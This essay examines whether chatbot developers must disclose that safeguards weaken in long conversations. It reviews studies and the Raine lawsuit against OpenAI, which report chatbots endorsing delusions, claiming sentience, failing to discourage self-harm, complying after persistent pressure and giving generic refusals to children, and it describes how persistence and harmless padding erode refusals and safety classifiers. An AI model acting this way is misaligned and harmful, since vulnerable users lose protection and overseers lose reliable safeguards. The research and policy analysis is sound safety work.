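# Duties to disclose that chatbot safeguards weaken in long conversations

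## Long conversations, weakening safeguards and the duty in question

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI said publicly that ChatGPT's safeguards work less reliably in long conversations than in short ones. A safeguard is any trained behaviour, filter or product feature meant to prevent harmful replies; one example is pointing a suicidal user to a crisis line. Researchers have since measured similar weakening in models from other companies. It is much less clear whether a developer that knows this about its own product must tell users, the businesses that build on its model, regulators or the public, and whether telling them is enough.

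OpenAI disclosed this problem in one paragraph of *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a long post about how ChatGPT treats users in distress. It wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", and that as the exchange grows "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might eventually give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI said it was working to prevent this and looking for ways to make the chatbot behave well across separate conversations, so that a user who mentions suicide in one chat and then opens another still gets an appropriate reply.

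OpenAI did not say how long a conversation must run before safeguards weaken, beyond "many messages", or how often this happens, beyond "sometimes". It also did not say which models it meant, although it had made GPT-5 the default that same month and was bringing the older GPT-4o back for paying users. In the same post, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 produced "non-ideal" replies in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. It therefore had some way of counting bad replies, but a reader cannot tell whether anyone had counted them by conversation length. The company did not say when it discovered the problem, only that it had "learned over time".

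OpenAI published all this on its website. A spokesperson repeated it almost word for word the next day, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*, by which time the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide were suing the company. In the chat window, users instead saw "gentle reminders during long sessions" from 4 August, which encouraged them to take breaks, as 9to5Mac (2025) reported. Users can't learn from such a reminder that the next reply may be less safe than the first.

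Microsoft had been more specific two years earlier. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot was in limited preview and its problem was milder, largely a matter of tone. In February 2023, a week into the preview, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions "of 15 or more questions" Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. The company then limited each conversation to six chat turns and put a turn counter at the bottom of every reply.

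### Why message 300 differs from message 1

Training fixes the weights of a chatbot's model, the very large set of numbers that determine its replies, and ordinary chatting does not alter them. During a conversation, only the text the model reads changes. Engineers call this text the model's context.

A model rereads the conversation for each reply rather than remembering it as a person would. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, describes each request to the model as "independent and stateless", so the software sends the earlier messages again along with the new one. In OpenAI's example, a knock-knock joke, the program sends "knock knock", the model's "Who's there?" and the user's "Orange" in a single request. The model can treat "Orange" as part of a joke only because the first two lines are there. Its answer is then included in the next request. A thread, meaning one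 continuous conversation whose earlier messages the chatbot can still draw on, is in practice a document that gets longer with each exchange.

The text a model reads in a conversation can become very long. In *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, puts the limit for its current leading models at a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Near the limit, the application can ask the model to summarise the conversation and then replace the original text with the summary, which may lose details. Some chat products instead drop the oldest messages. Either way, something a user disclosed early on could be missing from what the model reads later.

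When a developer tests a safeguard on single prompts, the model might read the developer's standing instructions and one alarming sentence, then reply with a hotline number. In a real conversation, the reply at message 300 depends on 299 earlier messages, 149 of which the model wrote itself, in whatever tone the conversation had settled into. The two inputs have little in common apart from the alarming sentence, so success in the test is weak evidence that the safeguard will work late in a long conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) points out that most safety training has the same gap, because developers mostly train on short, single-prompt examples of harmful requests and give feedback on isolated replies.

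Salmani and Lewis also suggest how the earlier text in a conversation might weaken safeguards. Half-refusals and small concessions stay in the context, and a model that continues the pattern may keep conceding. In their simulated conversations, the model's safe replies kept getting rarer even as the simulated user's messages grew milder, which would be strange if only the latest message mattered. They caution, though, that a mild-looking message can still serve a harmful aim. A University of Oxford team found that replacing a single concerning reply early in a conversation made the later exchanges safer. Both results fit the idea that a model's past replies influence its later ones. Neither identifies the mechanism inside the model, and OpenAI's phrase "may degrade" does not specify one.

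Long conversations create a second problem that is easily confused with weakening safeguards. People often reveal distress in pieces, such as a missed class and later a sleepless night, none of which would cause alarm on its own. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) placed the same five signs of trouble in an everyday conversation, either together in its 21st user message or scattered through it. Most of the models they tested responded far worse to the scattered version. Because the conversation was equally long in both cases, length alone cannot explain the gap, which came more from safeguards never starting than from their fading. A developer that tests only with explicit, single-message crises will overstate its protection against both problems, but a fix for fading would not necessarily help a model notice scattered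 signs.

Anthropic already tells programmers about a related decline. In *Context windows*, it writes that "accuracy and recall degrade" as the context grows, an effect known as context rot. This statement is about getting facts right. A model that loses track of facts might well lose track of a warning sign too, but this is an inference from the documentation, not a claim Anthropic makes there.

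### What counts as long

OpenAI's example ran two measures together, "many messages" and "a long period of time", and there is a third that matters as much.

The number of turns in a thread is the measure closest to the amount of text the model processes. In the following sections, a turn is one message from the user or one reply from the chatbot. Researchers count turns differently. Peart and colleagues count a message and its reply as one turn, so their 21 turns are 42 messages. Salmani and Lewis count every message separately, so their longest conversations, at 101 turns, contain about fifty replies. Any rule that includes a number has to define what is being counted. Even a careful count is a rough guide to length, since one pasted document can add more text than a hundred short messages.

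*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the mean was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations must account for much of the total. Even among these users, a warning set to appear at message 100 would never have appeared in at least half of the conversations.

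Session length, the hours of continuous use, reflects the person's state more than the model's. People become more tired and absorbed as time passes, and timed reminders also depend on elapsed time. But a new session can easily begin with the old context still in place. Someone who stops at midnight and returns to the same thread at breakfast restarts any timer from zero, but the model still reads everything from the night before.

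Context can also carry over between conversations, because many chatbots now keep notes. In Anthropic's account, Claude writes down a preference, and two days later the software inserts the note into a new conversation before the user has typed anything. Starting a new conversation therefore clears less than it seems to. Some users carry context over by hand. One participant in the chat-log study had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into one conversation after another. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the case of Allan Brooks, who exchanged more than a million words with ChatGPT in nearly a month. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one set of repairs for risk that builds within a single long conversation and another for risk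 that builds across several.

### What goes wrong

"Safeguards weaken" covers at least three different failures, and a duty that suits one of them may suit another badly.

In the simplest case, the model refuses a request and later complies. Salmani and Lewis studied this by having a second copy of each model play a user who keeps pressing for specialised medical advice or information about building weapons. Such a user is trying to get past the safeguard, so telling them that safeguards weaken with persistence amounts to advising them to keep pressing, and the person at risk may be somebody else.

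A chatbot fails differently when it endorses a delusion, which is a fixed belief that contrary evidence does not shift. It treats the belief as true or adds to it. Over weeks of conversation, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands and that signals from his future self showed he could not die. Brooks was not trying to break the safeguards, and a conversation like his may contain no early refusal against which to measure a decline. Cause and effect are also harder to separate. In the chat-log study, messages in which the chatbot presented itself as sentient were much more common in longer conversations, but Moore and colleagues note that such messages could be a cause or a result of the heavy use.

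OpenAI's own example illustrates the third failure, in which the chatbot stops steering a user in crisis towards help. The chatbot can fail this way without supplying anything dangerous, simply by carrying on with the conversation and leaving out the hotline. Length doesn't fully explain this failure either. Across threads of every length in the logs, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after only slightly more than half of the 69 messages expressing suicidal thoughts.

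*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) found that adding earlier messages to real conversations made models endorse delusions more and discourage harm less, but did not measurably change their active help with harm. This is a reason to treat these failures separately. A developer could truthfully report that its chatbot is no more likely to give dangerous instructions late in a conversation, yet omit what users most need to know, which is that it becomes more likely to endorse delusions and less likely to discourage harm.

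### The duty, in four questions

A developer can find out whether safeguards weaken in long conversations because it trains the model and can test it at any length. If it also runs the chatbot, it holds the conversations. A deployer, meaning a business that offers the model to users in its own product, may have little beyond the developer's documentation. Often one company is both developer and deployer. A company may be able to detect a problem without knowing about it. Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, reports that the company's own safety tooling repeatedly flags ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This shows that OpenAI could have detected the problem, but not that anyone looked. A duty that covers only what a company actually knows would give companies a reason not to test, since they could comply most easily by not finding out.

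A company that knows only that its "safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions" knows too little for a deployer or regulator to act on. They could act on a more specific finding, for example that a model fails to offer help twice as often after 200 messages. OpenAI later announced reliability of over 95% in longer conversations, according to The Decoder, which is less specific. How useful that figure is depends on how long the conversations were and which failures counted. Adler has warned, in a post quoted in a Santa Clara University article, that AI companies will be more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

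The duty is owed to four groups, which need different information. A user needs a short on-screen warning early enough to change what happens next. A deployer needs to know at what length to reset a conversation or bring in a human, and a regulator needs the tests themselves. The public, including researchers and users' parents, needs enough information to compare products. OpenAI's post reached the public best, and the other groups could see it only if they happened to read the company's website.

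Developers may have no duty beyond disclosure. Or disclosure may be only a stopgap that a developer owes until it has repaired the fault, in which case the real argument is about how quickly and how well it must make the repair.

The duty to disclose that safeguards weaken in long conversations concerns a danger that comes from the product. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) discusses a separate duty, under which a company would have to alert the police or a potential victim about a dangerous user.

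Five positions have support. The first four are compatible with one another, and their supporters disagree mostly about which should come first.

- Warn users, inside the product, that its safeguards become less reliable as a conversation grows.
- Interrupt or cap long sessions, so that people have to pause or start a new thread.
- Change the model and its defaults, so that there is less to warn about.
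- Publish test results by length of conversation, so that outsiders can check the developer's account.
- Add no new duty, because existing law already reaches careless companies and another warning may do little good.

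## How far safeguards weaken as conversations lengthen

OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but it did not say how quickly. Measuring the rate requires comparing the same safeguard early and late in a conversation while keeping everything else as constant as possible. This is hard because people write different things at message 300 than at message 3. The published studies vary mainly in which of these differences they controlled for, so their results mean little unless the reader knows how each study was designed.

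### Real conversations, replayed at different lengths

Moore and colleagues came closest to a controlled test on real conversations with *DelusionEval* (August 2026). They used passages of up to 20 messages from the transcripts of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. For each user message in a passage, the model under test read the real transcript up to that point and wrote one reply. A second model scored the reply and the researchers discarded it, so the next test again used the original transcript. This makes the comparison better controlled but less realistic, because one bad reply cannot influence the next.

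To test the effect of length, researchers placed up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each passage, leaving the passage itself unchanged, and gave the result to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. In passages where the user had expressed suicidal intent, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies without the added history and in 41.1% with 350 earlier messages added.

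Failures therefore rose by more than a third, but the differences between models were even larger. With short histories, Claude Haiku 4.5 did best among the models from other companies, discouraging self-harm in 52.3% of replies, while the small Qwen3.5-9B did so in 5.7%. GPT-5.4 still did so in 58.9% of replies after 350 extra messages. Some replies in these passages probably needed no such intervention, so a perfect chatbot would not score 100%. On this measure, many users would gain more by switching models than by keeping their conversations short.

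The researchers also estimated the effect of each additional 100 messages, after allowing for how often the chatbot's earlier messages had shown the same behaviour. Replies that professed friendship, romance or a unique bond became about 6 percentage points more common. Delusional replies, such as claims to be sentient, became about 4 points more common, and replies that discouraged harm became about 4 points less common. The researchers found no effect distinguishable from zero for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) or for active help with harm.

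Those last two results need different interpretations. Flattery was common from the start, so it could have measurably increased or decreased.

In the short version, GPT-5.4 helped with harm in 0.7% of replies about violence and in none about self-harm. Only 49 passages tested for this, so the test could easily have missed a rise from almost never to occasionally.

Other samples are also small, with self-harm passages from six people and violence passages from four. Only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, so the 41.1% and 30.0% figures come from slightly different sets of passages. The researchers repeated the measurement on a fixed set of passages for delusional replies and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm. OpenAI and Google supported the project.

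The scoring is also uncertain. The paper's 77.9% accuracy figure for its AI judge comes from an earlier check of a Gemini model. GPT-5.1, which did the scoring, matched the human majority on 79.8% of labels, with a kappa of 0.509 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Errors spread evenly across short and long histories would obscure a difference rather than create one. But the judge also read the preceding messages, and if it overlooked more as they accumulated, it would have missed some delusional replies, making their rise look too small, and some attempts to discourage harm, making their fall look too large. The rise in delusional replies is therefore the more reliable finding.

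It is also unclear how well a replay represents a real conversation. GPT-4o wrote most of the chatbot's side of these transcripts, and GPT-5.4 might never have let a conversation reach the same point. On the other hand, the replay leaves out memory and other product features that could make the replies worse. When the researchers replayed the conversations with GPT-4o itself, it gave delusional replies 50.3% of the time, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. They expected some gap because they had picked the passages for their harmful content, but they also suspect that the missing features contributed.

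### Users who keep asking

In September 2026, Salmani and Lewis measured a failure in which a model refuses a harmful request and later complies. They tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on two requests. For short conversations, they gave each side two possible messages at every step and generated every resulting conversation up to the chatbot's sixth reply. For long ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each combination of model and request, each running to the 51st reply. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

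| Model | Request | Safe at reply 1 | Safe at reply 6 | Safe at reply 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In every row, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the total fall had happened by the sixth reply. The decline continued much more slowly over the next 45 replies. "Long-conversation failure" is a slightly misleading name, since a user who persists for five minutes sees most of the decline.

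Salmani and Lewis call their results a proof of concept, which seems right. They tested two requests, used one automated classifier whose labels no human checked, and ran the models without the filters that commercial products add. The results show that a model can refuse almost every time at first and still comply most of the time later, but these rates are poor estimates of how often ChatGPT or Claude would do so.

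Commercial models' safeguards weakened less in at least one comparable test. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,345 Japanese conversations about medical ethics, each with three increasingly harmful questions. The median safety score, out of 10, fell from 9.5 to 6.5 and then to 5.5. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9.0 throughout, and GPT-5 stayed between 8.0 and 9.0, while several models specialised for medicine ended below 4.0. The fall in the median reflects the more harmful questions as well as the longer conversation.

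Safeguards do not always keep weakening as a conversation continues. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested 4,000 conversations in which users said they meant to treat themselves. Unsafe guidance appeared in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, 495 had a safe third reply.

A chatbot can also get worse by becoming more cautious. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) had an AI model play children aged 7 to 11 who asked five questions in a row. Stronger models' scores stayed nearly level, while weaker models' scores fell by up to 0.959 points on a five-point scale at their lowest. The weaker models gave more generic refusals and less emotional support but mostly did not produce harmful content, so a simple count of unsafe replies would miss the decline or even record it as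 an improvement. Telling the chatbots the child's age raised their scores but did not significantly slow the decline.

### ChatGPT in the app, and newer models

Researchers usually access a model through its API, the interface for programmers, because software can then run thousands of conversations unattended. Ordinary users access the same model through an app, which adds the company's own instructions and filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. The Princeton-led team wrote 14 openings about conspiracies, mania, psychosis and pseudoscience, and ran each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, in the app and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 exchanges each. An AI model played the user, and for the app versions research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand. Two people graded every reply.

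In the app, the two models referred the user to outside help about equally often overall, but at different times. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth exchange and then declined, much as OpenAI had described in its hotline example. GPT-5 made few referrals at first and more as the conversation went on, with a peak near the end. Referrals therefore don't have to decline as a conversation lengthens, at least over 20 exchanges. An average for the whole conversation would have hidden this difference between the models.

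GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. GPT-5 looked somewhat better through the API than in the app. Comparing the models through the API alone would therefore overstate how much OpenAI had improved the behaviour users saw in the app.

The team then compared its October 2025 API results with August results from Spiral-Bench, an earlier benchmark that used the same 14 openings. GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, but roughly the reverse in October, under the same name. GPT-4o's results barely changed, so a difference in testing is unlikely to explain the shift. A figure that a developer publishes for a named model could therefore be accurate at first and badly wrong two months later.

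The audit had 14 conversations in each condition, so it can detect only large differences. Its human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours), and it used temporary chats, which exclude memory. Counting referrals also reveals little about what happens after them. In one conversation, GPT-5 persuaded the simulated user to call a crisis line, then kept replying warmly as the user claimed to be typing from an ambulance and later from a hospital.

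Both models are now old, but newer models are not always safer. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave delusional replies about half the time, compared with 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 15.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. The most recent evidence is from the Oxford study of November 2026, in which Peart and colleagues ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 met the standards set by mental health support workers in 68–97% of conversations when the signs of distress appeared together, and in 59–87% when they were scattered. That gap is smaller than most, but because every conversation had the same length, the study cannot show whether these models' safeguards weaken as conversations lengthen. Independent researchers do not seem to have tested models released since GPT-5.4 in conversations of hundreds of messages yet.

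### Length, content or the person

Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length caused the decline they measured. The number of messages, the user's pressure and the model's concessions all grew together in their conversations, so any of them could have caused it.

Length alone is not enough to weaken safeguards. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the weakening inside three open-weight models. As a model writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The team had each model play 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and averaged the activations for each character and for the model behaving normally. Subtracting the average of all the characters from the normal average gives a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it indicates how close the model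 is to the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be.

The researchers then simulated conversations of up to 15 exchanges on four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual position during coding and writing help, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI, a change the team calls persona drift. Because the conversations had the same maximum length, the difference must come from their subjects. Distance from the usual position was loosely correlated (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful replies to a following question. A model playing an angel was about as far from that position as one playing a demon, but less likely to do harm.

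Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position, measured from its internal activations, but little of the change in position from one reply to the next. This is hard to reconcile with Salmani and Lewis's finding that replies became less safe even as the simulated user's messages grew milder, although that study measured labelled replies rather than activations. Lu and colleagues also note that the latest message depends on the conversation before it. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for an hour will write a different next message from someone who has just arrived, so the earlier conversation can make replies less safe by changing what the user writes.

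To test whether drift causes harm, Lu and colleagues changed the models' activations directly. Whenever a model's position fell below a set threshold, their software moved it back up to the threshold and changed nothing else. This method, which they call activation capping, cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. However, that figure comes from prompts that push a model into a harmful role, and the evidence for long conversations is a few replayed cases. In one, a model told a user with growing delusions about AI that they were touching "the edges of something real". With capping, it answered the same user messages with appropriate caution. The conversation was the same length both times, so length cannot have been the whole cause of the harmful reply. The team used simulated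 users and did not test any leading commercial model.

Harmless text can weaken safety classifiers, the separate programs that scan text for dangerous content. *LongGuard* (2026) tested these filters by adding harmless padding around an unsafe passage. As the padding grew from about 250 tokens to 32,000, the share of unsafe material that the classifiers caught fell from 76.04% to 25.10%. When unsafe material filled the same length, they still caught about two-thirds of it, so most of the loss came from dilution and a smaller part from length itself. In one of Lu and colleagues' cases, harmless text had the opposite effect on a chatbot. After a prompt had pushed the model into a criminal role, a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back towards its usual position, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

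The effect of length on accuracy also varies. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested three models on factual questions in different kinds of conversation. When the conversation contained misleading material, Qwen2.5 became less accurate as the conversation lengthened, and less likely to answer "I don't know". DeepSeek stayed as accurate and gave that answer more often.

How the user responds can matter more than the number of messages. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study by researchers at Vals AI and Stanford, ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, with small variations on the same scenarios. When the teenager pushed back on an answer, the chatbots failed to keep proper limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse more often, by 10 to 12 percentage points. More than 80% of the chatbots showed this pattern when they had no instructions about teenage users.

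*DelusionEval* comes closest to separating the effect of length from that of content, since its estimates adjust for how often the chatbot had already behaved badly. Extra messages still had an effect after this adjustment. But the adjustment covers only the chatbot's side of the history, and only one kind of behaviour at a time. Any effect of conviction or despair building up in the user's messages is still counted as an effect of length. A cleaner test would put 350 messages about recipes and homework before the same passage. If discouragement of self-harm fell just as far, the cause would be length.

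The remaining possibility is that some people both talk for longer and receive worse replies. Moore and colleagues' chat logs from 19 users fit this idea, but they also suggest that harmful content prolongs conversations. After a message from either side expressing romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average as after other messages, even allowing for how far along they already were. In the three messages after the user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

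These logs cannot settle the matter because they include no contented heavy users for comparison. The users volunteered because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. But differences between users cannot easily explain the *DelusionEval* result, because the same people's messages drew worse replies when more history came before them. The best reading of the evidence is that a chatbot's behaviour depends more on what a conversation contains than on how long it is. Length matters mostly because it gives harmful content time to build up and can hide warning signs that a filter should catch.

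### More replies mean more chances to fail

Even a safeguard that never weakened would be more likely to fail at least once in a long conversation, because each reply is another chance to fail. Suppose the safeguard has the same probability p of failing on every reply, regardless of what happened before. The chance of at least one failure in n replies is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. With an invented failure rate of 0.1% per reply, that chance is 1.0% over 10 replies and 39.4% over 500.

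Now suppose the safeguard does weaken, and the failure rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% per reply after reply 100. The chance of at least one failure in 500 replies is then 1 − (0.999^100 × 0.998^400), or 59.4%.

| Replies | Constant rate of 0.1% | Rate doubles after reply 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 25.9% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 59.4% |

About two-thirds of the risk at 500 replies would exist even if safeguards did not weaken. A collection of tragic long conversations, however large, therefore cannot show by itself that safeguards degrade. Showing this requires failure rates per reply at different points in the conversation, which *DelusionEval* and Salmani and Lewis both provide. A developer could also truthfully deny any degradation while its heaviest users faced about 40 times the risk of someone who asked only ten questions.

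Failures cluster in the same conversations, so the formula probably overstates how many conversations contain one. As a rough check, if failures in *TAF-MED* had been independent, its three failure rates would imply that about 87% of conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. The actual figure was 71.6%, and the conversations that did go wrong contained more unsafe replies on average than the formula predicts.

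The two sources of risk also need different remedies. If a fresh thread fully restored the safeguard, splitting the 500 replies into five threads of 100 would lower the chance of a failure from 59.4% to 39.4%. Lowering it further would require the developer to make each reply safer or the user to send fewer messages.

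## The case for warning users, and the lawsuits behind it

Users can end a long conversation early or split it into shorter ones, but they have a reason to only if they know that safeguards weaken as a conversation grows. Supporters of a warning argue that users can't easily discover this themselves. At message 300, a user sees a single reply that is as fluent and friendly as the first. They could ask the same thing in a new chat, but few people would think to, and one comparison proves little because replies vary anyway. The developer can repeat that comparison across many conversations.

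A safeguard that works early in a conversation can make the problem worse, because someone who mentions a dark thought and gets a hotline number will reasonably expect the safeguard to work again. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, make this point in the *First Amended Complaint* from their law firm, Edelson. They argue that hotline messages gave "a false impression of safety" while ChatGPT kept the conversation going.

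A user who knew that safeguards weaken in long conversations could start a new thread. Judging by GPT-5.4's results in *DelusionEval*, this might remove about a quarter of the failures to discourage self-harm late in a long chat, provided the product's memory doesn't carry over the old conversation. The user could also stop for the night, or continue but check the late replies with another person, which still helps when memory is on.

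The main advantage of a warning is that a company can display it the week it learns of a problem, whereas retraining a model may take months. A warning also leaves the choice with the user, so a novelist working through a long draft with a chatbot can read it and continue.

Warnings are harder to justify for the people their supporters most want to protect. Someone who already trusts the chatbot more than their family may not believe a small-print warning about it, and whether users heed such warnings at all has to be tested in experiments. But a warning can also reach people before they are in trouble, as well as the people around them.

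### What the attorneys general asked for

In a letter dated 9 December, dozens of state and territorial attorneys general (2025) made a version of this argument to thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character Technologies. They asked each company to commit by 16 January 2026 to making sixteen changes. The letter has no legal force of its own. The attorneys general wrote that their states' laws require companies "to warn users of applicable risks", and that they were "concerned" the companies were breaking those laws. They did not claim that a court had found a breach.

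They addressed sycophantic and delusional output. None of the sixteen items mentions conversation length, although OpenAI had published its admission more than three months earlier. Three are still directly relevant to the issue.

Item 4 calls for "clear and conspicuous warnings" about unintended and potentially harmful outputs, permanently visible on the screen where the user types. A permanent notice needs no timer or message counter, so users would still see it if they returned to a conversation the next day. But it would look the same at message 1 and message 300, and the item doesn't require companies to explain that later replies are less reliable. ChatGPT already had a line under its input box telling users that it can make mistakes. OpenAI could add a few words about harmful replies and claim to have complied without telling users anything about long conversations.

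Item 10, a request that companies notify users "promptly, clearly, and directly" if they were exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs, suits the problem better. The notice would be about the user's own conversations, and a company could send it by email, outside the thread where the chatbot might explain it away. A notice in the first week would have reached someone like Allan Brooks in time, because his delusion grew over nearly a month, but it would come too late for a crisis that unfolds in one night.

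The company would also have to find the bad replies, which the attorneys general defined broadly. Their letter counts an output as "delusional" if it is false or likely to mislead, including when the chatbot presents itself as a person. Even if the words "potentially harmful" narrow this definition, a company would need software to sort through an enormous number of conversations. The AI judge in *DelusionEval* matched the human majority on about four in five labels. A company relying on a similar tool would alarm many people needlessly and miss others who should have been warned.

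In Item 3, the attorneys general ask companies to recall a chatbot if they "cannot stem" its dangerous outputs, and refer them to the recall checklist of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that oversees household goods. A recall is technically simple for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers, because users have nothing to return, but nearly impossible for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The attorneys general did not specify a failure rate that would require a recall. GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies far less often than GPT-4o but still gave some, so a strict reading of "cannot stem" could force a much-improved model off the market.

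### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, the day OpenAI published its post about long conversations. Their son had died on 11 April. Edelson filed the amended complaint that October. What follows is the parents' account, and no court has yet ruled on whether it is true.

Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. His parents say that by March 2025 he was using it for an average of 3.7 hours a day, often past two in the morning, and that he eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day with it. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but that OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation. They also say the software scored a photograph he sent on his last night, which showed preparations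 for suicide, at 0% for self-harm risk.

The parents bring two failure-to-warn claims. The first is for strict liability, which does not depend on the maker having been careless. Under California law, they say, a maker must warn of dangers that were "known or knowable" from the science of the time. The second is for negligence, which depends on what a reasonably careful company would have done. The parents argue that OpenAI should have told regulators and families, as well as users, that ChatGPT becomes less safe in the course of ordinary use, which is very close to a duty to disclose that safeguards weaken in long conversations.

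The parents' most concrete evidence is a pair of test scores for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In August 2025, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5, which reports that model's safety tests. The parents infer from the card that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o with single prompts, each a harmful question that the model answered once. In the category for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% on that kind of test but 73.5% on tests with several rounds of conversation. Edelson argues that OpenAI had "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores" for a product it designed for long conversations.

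The gap is large, and a company that published only the first figure would have given a badly misleading picture. But the gap does not measure how far safeguards weaken as conversations get longer. The two tests may have differed in difficulty as well as format, and the parents do not specify how many rounds the conversations had, so "multiple rounds" could mean only three. The score also became public four months after Adam's death, and the complaint does not establish when OpenAI first obtained it.

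That date matters because a company can't warn of a flaw it didn't know about and couldn't have discovered. The parents allege that OpenAI learned of the flaw either from the safety testing before GPT-4o's launch, which it reportedly squeezed into a week, or in the months afterwards. They treat OpenAI's statement that it had "learned over time" as an admission that it had concealed the flaw. The phrase does show that OpenAI knew before it published the statement, but not for how long. The parents also argue that OpenAI disclosed the flaw only because of the lawsuit, which is possible, though the statement and the lawsuit appeared on the same day.

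The parents could cite better evidence than OpenAI's post to show that the weakening was knowable. After Microsoft capped the length of Bing's conversations in 2023, anyone building a chatbot had reason to test long ones. OpenAI had particular reason to do so because Bing ran on one of its models. OpenAI could answer that Bing's lapses in tone gave little hint that a chatbot would stop steering suicidal people towards help.

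The Raines, though, say the main fault was that OpenAI dropped a rule under which ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm at all. Their lawyers call OpenAI's account of safeguards weakening over time "a distraction". They allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced the rule with an instruction never to "change or quit the conversation", and that in February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. They add that in Adam's logs ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange. If they are right, a notice about long conversations would have described the smaller of two problems, and might have suggested to a worried parent that short ones were safe.

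### Would a warning have changed what happened?

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. It denied causing Adam's death and blamed any harm on his misuse of ChatGPT. It cited its terms of use, which require under-18s to have a parent's consent, forbid using the product for self-harm or bypassing its protections, and warn users against relying on its output as their only source of truth. It also argued that his suicidal thoughts predated his use of ChatGPT, and that the full logs show the chatbot directing him to seek help more than 100 times.

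The terms of use do little to answer a failure-to-warn claim. Users could learn from a ban what the company forbids, but not that safeguards weaken. The rule on parental consent has a similar gap, because a parent who gave consent in 2024 did so before OpenAI had said anything about the weakening. Misuse is also a difficult argument for the company because it had written instructions for how its chatbot should reply to suicidal users, so it evidently expected some people to use it while suicidal.

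The 100 referrals are a much better argument. If Adam carried on after reading more than 100 messages urging him to get help, it is hard to be confident that one more line of text would have stopped him.

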